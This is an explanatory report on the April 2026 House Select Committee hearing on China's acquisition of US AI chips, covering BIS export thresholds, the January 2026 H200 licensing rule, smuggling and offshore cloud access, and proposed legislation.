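# Legal purchases and smuggling in China's acquisition of US AI chips: the April 2026 House hearing

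## The hearing, its witnesses and the export rules in dispute

Chinese companies train and run much of their artificial intelligence on processors designed by American firms, mainly Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which of these processors buyers in China may have, because the Chinese military can use them too. Chinese firms have continued to gain access to them through legal purchases, smuggling, and renting time on machines in other countries. On 16 April 2026 a US House committee held a hearing on the subject, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", and that morning it also published a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*.

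### The committee and the people who spoke

The House Select Committee on China deals with America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It investigates, holds hearings and recommends bills, but it cannot send bills to the House floor, as standing committees such as Foreign Affairs do. Its report is therefore best read as a case for particular laws, based on court filings, press reports and AI companies' disclosures.

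John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the committee. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) begins with smuggling and a case, which he valued at $2.5 billion, against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. He then extended his accusations to all of Chinese AI, from the machines that make chips to the models that run on them. He concluded that China is "willing to buy what they can, and steal what they cannot".

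Chips took up a large part of the hearing, but Democrats also raised other issues. André Carson of Indiana opened for them. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, he agreed that the Commerce Department should pursue companies that break the rules, then spent most of the statement on domestic policy. He complained that a $100,000 fee on the H-1B visas many AI researchers use, together with cuts to university grants, would leave the United States with less technology worth taking. Ro Khanna of California, the ranking member (the senior Democrat on the committee), asked the witnesses about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), he also asked whether the Commerce Department's AI institute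 needed strengthening.

The committee's event page, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), lists three witnesses and links to the video. Dmitri Alperovitch co-founded and chairs Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, and became known in computer security as chief technology officer of CrowdStrike. Yusuf Mahmood directs work on AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose policies are close to the Trump administration's, and had just co-written a study of how ready the US government is for AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China centre, studies Chinese industrial policy and co-wrote a 2025 RAND study of Beijing's support for China's AI industry.

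Each witness submitted a written statement and then spoke, and the wording sometimes differs. Alperovitch wrote that giving China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the "space race"; Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes him as saying "moon race" at the hearing. Chan wrote that export controls are "only partial solutions with both benefits and costs". New Kerala's *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing* quotes Chan as saying that they are "not a panacea" and "have bought us some time". These differences in tone do not change anyone's position. Moolenaar's published text is the version prepared for delivery, while Carson's is a transcript.

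### AI chips and compute

A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI chip is built for the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Each calculation is simple, but there are an enormous number of them, so the processor has thousands of small calculating units that do many at the same time. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are AI chips, and its newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, are faster. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside each processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it working.

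Engineers train a leading AI model by dividing the work among thousands of chips. The chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow link between them can waste much of the speed of each. Using the finished model to answer users, called inference, takes more chips. The *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) puts the scale of American data centres at hundreds of thousands of AI processors.

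Compute is the processing power available for all this. The *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) breaks a country's compute down into how many chips it has, how powerful they are and how well they work together. A company can partly make up for a shortfall in one of these with more of another. Chan noted that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, joins large numbers of weaker chips into powerful systems, though these use more electricity. This makes regulation harder, because a limit on any single property of a chip leaves the others unrestricted.

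### What an export licence is

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian technology needs one and enforces the rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

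According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Act governs not only exports but also re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, whether or not the person making them is American. BIS also applies its rules to many goods made abroad, if they contain enough American content or were made with American technology and equipment. This matters here because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips. A server can go from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without entering the United States and still need an American licence for the last leg.

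Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and its recipient. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and an Entity List of foreign organisations. Controlled exports to those organisations need a licence because of what BIS believes the organisations do. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that the Entity List applies to named firms and named subsidiaries, so a company can sometimes avoid it by restructuring.

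BIS can approve exports that require a licence, but how likely it is to do so depends largely on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse, which some lawyers cited by the Congressional Research Service regard as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application against stated conditions and may approve it.

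Diversion means sending a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the one declared. If the papers for a server name a customer in Malaysia, and that customer sends it on to Shanghai without a licence, the server has been diverted. The first sale may still have been legal, and the manufacturer may not have known about the onward shipment.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 (WITA, *U.S. Export Controls Against China*, 2024). They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which came under the limit because Nvidia had slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

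In October 2023 BIS changed its limits to use total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. A slower link to other chips no longer kept a chip outside the rules, so the A800 and H800 came under control. Within weeks Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was a cut-down H100 with fewer calculating units but fast memory, which suited it to inference. The Congressional Research Service describes Nvidia and its rival AMD as designing chips to fall just below BIS's limits.

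US policy changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April, officials had told Nvidia that the H20 would need a special licence (Caixin Global, 2025), but in July the administration reversed itself and promised to grant licences (Built In, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). BIS approved the H20 and AMD's MI308 in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

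The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. Unlike the H20 and its predecessors, which Nvidia had weakened for China, the H200 was the company's second-best product line. Until the announcement, BIS had reviewed applications to export it to China under a presumption of denial. A rule that BIS released on 13 January 2026 and published two days later put the H200 and similar chips under case-by-case review, subject to conditions that include volume caps and testing in the United States.

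At the time of the hearing, Blackwell chips were still off limits to buyers in China, the H200 and H20 were available under licence, and the L20 and L2 fell outside the licence requirement. Participants argued about smuggling and about whether the government should have allowed H200 sales to China at all.

### What the witnesses asked for

Alperovitch argued that China is held back by a shortage of compute rather than of talent, data or money, and that Washington should grant no licences to export advanced AI chips there. He also wanted more enforcement against smugglers, and identity checks on cloud customers to stop Chinese companies from training models on chips abroad.

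Mahmood (2026) mentioned chips only in passing in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, which is mainly about distillation, sabotage, and the theft of trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). His proposals included security standards for AI companies and much better funding for expert offices such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

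Chan argued that the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry faster. He would keep the controls but use them selectively, and put most of the effort into strengthening American AI.

### "Buy" and "steal"

The report is more complicated than its title, which suggests two routes, one legal and one illegal. The House Select Committee on the CCP divided its eight findings into two parts, "What China Can Buy" and "What China Must Steal". The first part covers chipmaking equipment, lawful purchases of AI chips, and the use of American chips through the cloud, meaning by remote connection to a data centre elsewhere. The second covers the servicing of restricted machines, orders that Chinese designers place with foreign chip factories through shell companies, chip smuggling, distillation, and weak penalties.

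Offshore access thus sits on the "buy" side. The committee called restrictions on reaching advanced chips through the cloud "non-existent", and asked Congress for new laws to close loopholes through which Chinese firms "lawfully access advanced American chips and cloud compute". Some of its other wording could suggest that offshore access is illegal, but a company can get around a rule without breaking it. The committee found that China "bypasses" export controls through the cloud, and Moolenaar's opening statement presented supercomputers in Malaysia and "outright chip smuggling", one right after the other, as two ways around the rules.

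At the start of the second part, the committee explained that it was using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense". It wrote that some of the conduct is "plainly unlawful", while some "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". It did not say which findings belong in which group, but its recommendations give a fair indication. It asked Congress to define hostile distillation as a kind of controlled technology transfer, and to have BIS "clarify" that servicing certain machines in China is a violation. Both requests suggest that existing law is unclear on these points.

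Chip smuggling is a crime. Under the 2018 Act, it is an offence to wilfully send a controlled chip to China without the required licence, and prosecutors have charged people with doing so. "Steal" is still an odd word for it, because the buyers generally pay. In one Texas case that Alperovitch described, a businessman and his company received more than $50 million by wire from China to fund the scheme. The chips were shipped without the government's permission, but they were not stolen from Nvidia.

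For AI chips, the committee's two headings therefore hold three classes of conduct:

- Permitted sales: a buyer in China obtains the chip itself, either because its performance falls below the limits or because BIS has granted a licence.
- Permitted use abroad: the chip stays in a data centre outside China, and a Chinese company uses it from a distance.
- Unlawful diversion: someone moves a controlled chip to China, or to a barred user, without the licence that the move requires.

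A B200 in a Malaysian building could belong to either of the last two, depending on whether it stays there or is shipped to China. That was the law as the committee read it in April 2026, and BIS has since changed it. Under a rule in force from 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier offshore projects. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) considers those assertions open to challenge, so whether the earlier projects were permitted is now partly in dispute.

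## Lawful purchases: chips below the limits and licensed H200s

For lawful sales to China, BIS draws a line: chips below it need no licence, and chips above it do.

### How BIS scores a chip

The dividing line comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023. It gives each chip a score for total processing performance, or TPP:

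TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula starts with a 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number. A chip usually works about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is about the same at any bit length. If the scores differ, the highest one is used.

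Nvidia counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations in its data sheets, so its figures already include the factor of 2. It rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high that depends on skipping zeros, but BIS does not count it. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is the same.

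The second measure, performance density, is TPP per square millimetre of chip. Without it, a company could import many small, efficient chips, each with a low TPP, and join them together. A data-centre chip comes under control if it meets any line of this table:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
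| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

An exporter can ship a data-centre chip in the lower band to China without a licence if it notifies BIS in advance and BIS does not object. The rule is more lenient towards chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which are controlled only at a TPP of 4,800 or more.

### Chips just below the limits

A near-threshold chip is one whose performance falls just below the level at which controls apply. The three that Nvidia announced for China in late 2023 came very close:

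| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 294.5 | 5.24 |

The L20's TPP of 1,912 is above 1,600, so it stays within the limits only because its density of 3.14 is just under 3.2. The L2 is much denser, but its TPP is 56 points below 1,600, so that density limit doesn't apply. The H20, a cut-down version of the H100, has the same area but less computing capacity, which lowers both its TPP and its density. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

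TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's weakened H20 can read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, when a chip answers users' questions. Officials brought the H20 under a licence requirement in April 2025 but did not change the TPP formula.

The House Select Committee on the CCP described sales of the L20 and L2 as "relatively limited" in April 2026. Demand for newer chips of this kind has since grown. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, those three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, and total orders from China passed 6 million.

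Nvidia will probably fill only a small part of these orders. One source told Reuters that Nvidia had warned its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. For the three companies, that would mean roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion. Another source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that customers were to get samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from early 2027. These cards had therefore added almost nothing to China's compute by the end of 2026.

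The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card, meant for powerful professional computers. If BIS treats it as one, its TPP can be up to 4,800, two and a half times that of the L20. The three companies plan to use it mainly for inference, which is data-centre work, but whether the 4,800 limit applies depends on what the maker designed and marketed the card for. A year earlier, Chinese firms had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would let them buy something stronger. Two of the sources thought that hope had faded.

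### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 under case-by-case review, with conditions that the exporter must certify and support with data. An application without the certification is reviewed under a presumption of denial. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year.

The change covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that re-exports, exports from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese buyer who wants to resell H200s to another company in China therefore needs a second licence, which BIS would probably refuse. But BIS would have to learn of an unlicensed resale to act on it, and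 it cannot freely inspect buildings in China. The committee quoted a letter in which House members, writing about chipmaking machines, explained that inspection visits need the Chinese authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort. This difficulty with inspections also affects most of the conditions that follow.

To qualify under the BIS rule, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just high enough to include it. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops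 Nvidia from designing a new one to fit just under the limits. The limits apply to each chip separately, so a buyer can make up for using weaker chips by connecting more of them.

A volume cap is supposed to limit that. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of that product delivered to American customers for use in the United States between its launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send half a million to China. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales do not reduce Nvidia's allowance. It also excludes chips that smugglers bring in or that Chinese companies use abroad, so it limits only one source of China's compute.

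The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or divert chip-factory capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. The claim about capacity is hard to check because it requires a comparison with what the factories would have made without the sale. It is also a prediction, and if a shortage develops later, nobody can bring the chips back from China.

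The exporter must then screen its customers, confirming that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It must also describe the physical security at the site. A company that passes could still put the chips to military use later. Alperovitch argued that a civilian buyer is no safeguard, because Chinese law lets the authorities compel any company to cooperate with the military and intelligence services. He gave the example of Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. He treated that listing as equivalent to being a "military end user", but that is a separate category in BIS's rules, and the US government approved Tencent as a buyer of H200s.

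The rule has further conditions for buyers that rent out their computers, as Alibaba and Tencent do. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other countries. The buyer must have procedures to keep barred users out, and must not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The Chinese company keeps the records that would reveal a breach. A barred user could rent time through a front company, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Taken literally, the condition on weights would stop it from doing the same with a model trained on licensed H200s, but BIS would probably struggle to enforce that.

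An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves the United States. It checks the TPP, the speed and capacity of the memory, and the speed of the links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this in a press release as testing of "performance and security", but under the rule, the laboratory has to confirm only the technical specifications. The test can catch a chip that is more powerful than the licence allows, but it cannot affect who uses the chip after it arrives.

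The 25% charge is not in the BIS rule. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips as imports instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to come to the United States for testing anyway. The charge raises revenue and makes the H200 more expensive, but it does not control what happens to the chip in China.

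### What Washington licensed and what Beijing let in

The committee found that "China lawfully procures large volumes of advanced AI chips", but much of its evidence was about future supply. It said that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, that more than 400,000 chips "could reach" China's leading AI firms, and that Chinese cloud providers had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more.

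Washington granted licences, and Reuters reported in May 2026 that it had approved ten Chinese buyers, including those three. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, or about a million if all ten had the maximum. James added that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

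Deliveries were far smaller. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported that month that more buyers had been licensed but deliveries were negligible. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

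The largest figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered through intermediaries. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips held there have already reached China.

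Nvidia's accounts suggest that the figure of 600,000 H200s may well be too high. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales had included 600,000 H200s, each would have cost at most $4,000. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s sold in China for about 2 million yuan, or well over $30,000 a chip including the rest of the machine. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in other quarters, and some of the chips may have come by other routes, but Kessler's testimony in July makes large earlier deliveries unlikely. The evidence better supports sales in the high tens of thousands, with perhaps half of those chips on the mainland by November.

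Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 purchases. Reuters, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Some chips then arrived, but by November Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

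Chinese companies evidently wanted more chips than they were getting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China, were offered for more than 20 million yuan.

In the same announcement, Kress disclosed that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. As of mid-November 2026, Nvidia could still legally sell H200s to China under license but was not shipping them.

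### The case for selling

President Trump gave economic reasons for the policy. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide to the rule, quotes him as saying that it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". A 25% tariff on quarterly sales of $2.4 billion would come to about $600 million if it applied to the full sale price. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the change. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for it for months and has said that the restrictions cut the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

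Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument depends on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most Chinese AI developers use to run calculations on its chips. The committee itself wrote that most Chinese firms remain tied to CUDA, while a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives that do not work with one another. Developers who move to a Chinese chip have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. As long as they can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to do this, and Chinese chipmakers lose both the income and the users who would find and fix their software's faults. If the United States cuts developers off, they have to switch, and they may not switch back.

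Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. He was defending sales of the H20, which he described as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Supporters of H200 sales now have to make the same argument for a much stronger chip.

It also assumes that Chinese developers can choose which chips to buy. In practice Beijing has made much of that choice for them, and its July guidance looks like an attempt to avoid the dependence that Lutnick described. Beijing wanted companies to use American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and Chinese chips for inference. The committee quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." But three of China's largest technology companies then tried to buy more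 than 3 million Nvidia cards, mainly for inference. Lutnick's side is right that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia, but it is much less certain that this preference can survive Beijing's policy.

### The case against

Alperovitch, who opposed all licences, called the idea of getting a rival "addicted" to American technology a "ridiculous notion". In his comparison with Soviet rockets, he ruled out selling even the second-best. If he is right that China is short mainly of compute, an H200 helps China even when Alibaba uses it to train a commercial model, as the licence allows. The conditions in the January rule mostly aim to keep the chips from the wrong users, so they do not answer this objection. Only the ceiling and the volume cap address it, and the cap would allow very large sales.

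The committee also argued that every H200 sold to China takes high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity away from the United States and its allies. Three companies make this memory in significant quantities, and all three had warned that demand in 2026 would exceed what they could supply. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly asking one of them, Micron, for as much as it could deliver at any price. TSMC's lines for advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor, were already a bottleneck.

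Each H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and each B200 carries eight, so the memory in 400,000 H200s would be enough for 300,000 B200s. If there really were 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses, they held enough unused memory for 450,000 B200s. The argument does not apply to the L20 and L2, which use ordinary graphics memory and do not need the same packaging.

The January rule requires Nvidia to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders for its own chips, but this does not protect American companies that compete with Nvidia for memory. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and needs the same memory. If Nvidia put memory that Google wanted into H200s for China, no American order for an Nvidia chip would be late. The certification on factory capacity covers the making of chips but does not mention memory. The committee's argument is therefore strongest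 on memory, although the committee has not shown that any particular American project went without chips because of sales to China. Deliveries before the summer of 2026 were so small that the effect up to then cannot have been large.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the SCALE Act

The committee asked Congress to pass two bills on licensing. The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would require export licences for advanced AI chips going to "countries of concern" and give Congress a role in the process. According to Alperovitch's summary, the government would have to notify Congress before approving any such export, and the bill would require verifiable safeguards against military use and a guarantee that exports did not reduce the supply to American buyers.

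The committee presented the bill as replacing a system in which a chip is either permitted or prohibited. That description fits the L20 and the B200 fairly well, but not the H200, which BIS already reviews case by case under conditions similar to some of the bill's. For the H200, the main change would be that Congress would learn of a sale in time to object. Alperovitch called the bill "a sound framework", although it would regulate the licences he wanted to end.

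The SCALE Act would tie the limit to what China can make for itself. At present BIS sets a fixed number, such as a TPP of 21,000, which applies until officials write a new rule. Under the act, American companies could not sell China an advanced chip unless China was making its own alternative at scale, and the limit would rise as Chinese factories improved. The benefit is that each sale would add less to what China could get anyway. The H200 would probably fail this test today because Chinese chips do not yet match it.

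The difficulty is that someone would have to estimate, from outside China, how many chips the country produces and how good they are, while companies on both sides have an interest in the answer. Nvidia would want a high estimate so that it could sell more. The bill would also allow American chip sales only once Chinese competitors existed, whereas the administration argues that selling early keeps those competitors small.

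The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, but the bill had not become law when the Select Committee reported in April. The Select Committee gave no bill number for the SCALE Act, which suggests the bill was at an earlier stage. In October 2026 BIS was still reviewing H200 exports case by case, so the SCALE Act's moving limit had not replaced the January rule.

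## Using US chips in data centres outside China

The licensing rules for the H200 apply when a chip moves to a new place or a new owner. Renting time on a chip in Malaysia involves neither, so at the time of the hearing a Chinese company generally needed no American licence to do it. Offshore access therefore let Chinese developers use large numbers of Blackwell chips that they could not buy in China.

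### How a company in China trains a model in Malaysia

The arrangement starts when a cloud provider, a company that owns computers and rents them out, orders servers for a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. In April 2026 a seller could in practice ship even B200s to either country without a licence if the buyer was not Chinese.

A Chinese company then agrees to rent some or all of the machines. If the provider is too small to pay for thousands of chips, the Chinese company can pay in advance, or the provider can borrow against the rent it expects. Either way, the Chinese company's money ultimately pays for the hardware, but the provider legally owns it.

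Engineers in China log in to the machines over the network, send their program and training data, and get back reports on how the training is going. The distance hardly slows the work, because the heavy data traffic is between the chips, which are all in the same building.

The finished model is a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The company can then run the model in China on whatever chips it has there. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule put certain model weights on BIS's control list, but BIS removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

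When Chinese developers use US chips in data centres outside China, no controlled chip goes to China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Both opinions came years before the controls on AI chips. Those controls are meant to limit how much computing Chinese developers can do, and a test based on where the hardware goes does not serve that purpose well.

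In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) that the chip stays abroad while "the compute and most of the strategic benefit flows to China". Renting differs from owning in one way that matters to Washington, because a provider can cut off a customer, whereas nobody outside China can switch off an H200 in Shanghai. However, cutting off a customer only stops future work, and the customer keeps the models it has already trained.

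### ByteDance, Aolani Cloud and Alibaba

The House Select Committee on the CCP used ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, as its main example. The committee cited reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud, a provider in Singapore, to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal, which was about $100 million.

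Measured by TPP, 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s. The cost is roughly $69,000 per B200, about a fifth of what sellers in mainland China were asking per chip for Blackwell servers in October 2026, assuming the usual eight chips per server. This price difference gives companies that can use their chips abroad a strong financial reason to do so.

Aolani could hardly have taken on a project of this size without a customer like ByteDance. But an independent supplier can also depend heavily on one client, so this does not show that ByteDance owns or controls Aolani. The committee called Aolani a "conduit" but discussed the deal under "What China Can Buy", and did not say who financed the deal.

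It is also unclear how much of this capacity existed in April 2026. The committee wrote that ByteDance was deploying the chips, while Alperovitch wrote of "plans". He also wrote that the chips were meant to meet growing global demand from ByteDance's customers, which suggests that many of them were for answering users' questions. The committee, however, presented the deal mainly as a way to train advanced models.

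Its other example was Alibaba, which had reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported in November that a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US and Singapore authorities are investigating over suspected diversion of chips to China. The committee's report includes no reply from ByteDance, Aolani or Alibaba.

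### Why the provider's ownership matters

In April 2026 the need for a licence depended mainly on who was buying the chips. If an independent provider bought them and rented them to ByteDance, neither company normally needed one. Alperovitch cited section 744.6 of BIS's regulations as a possible exception. It restricts Americans from giving "support" to weapons programmes or military intelligence. He argued that supplying AI chips to any Chinese company could count as such support, because the Chinese state can compel companies to cooperate. BIS evidently does not read the section so broadly, since it has licensed H200 sales to Chinese companies.

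Buying through an overseas subsidiary was legally riskier. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary bought the B200s, the buyer would count as Chinese under export controls, even though the chips stayed outside China. Feith told the Senate that US controls had restricted sales to Chinese firms "whether in China or abroad" since 2022. The Biden administration later incorporated those restrictions into the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing but did not formally replace. Feith thought this had created a gap that Chinese companies had apparently been using for months to get advanced chips.

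The legal status of such purchases was therefore unclear at the time of the hearing. They probably still required a licence on paper, because BIS had not yet formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the rule were still valid.

BIS addressed the gap in a statement on 31 May 2026. By Feith's account, it told companies that they need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese firms in third countries such as Malaysia or Singapore. The statement did not cover renting. From June, a company clearly needed a licence to sell B200s to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could still rent them from an independent provider nearby.

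The seller needs a licence if a provider's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, whether the provider discloses that parent or hides it. Hidden ownership is difficult to prove because investigators have to find out who is behind the registered shareholders. Evidence of who financed the provider may not be enough, because a customer can pay for all of a provider's servers without owning any of its shares.

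Companies can evade the Entity List in a similar way, because it covers only named firms. According to Feith, the Commerce Department briefly extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but the administration shelved the change after Beijing threatened retaliation.

### Identity checks and the Remote Access Security Act

Alperovitch wanted "Know Your Customer" rules, which would make cloud providers identify their customers, much as banks do. These checks alone cannot stop Chinese companies from training models abroad. Aolani presumably knew that its customer was ByteDance and had no legal reason to turn it away. The checks become useful once the law restricts some customers, and then mainly against those who rent under another name.

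The committee asked Congress to direct BIS to require a licence for cloud access to controlled chips. BIS would apply this requirement to providers in the United States by restricting what Americans may do, and to chips abroad by restricting how buyers may use them. The committee also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would let BIS control cloud access as it controls exports.

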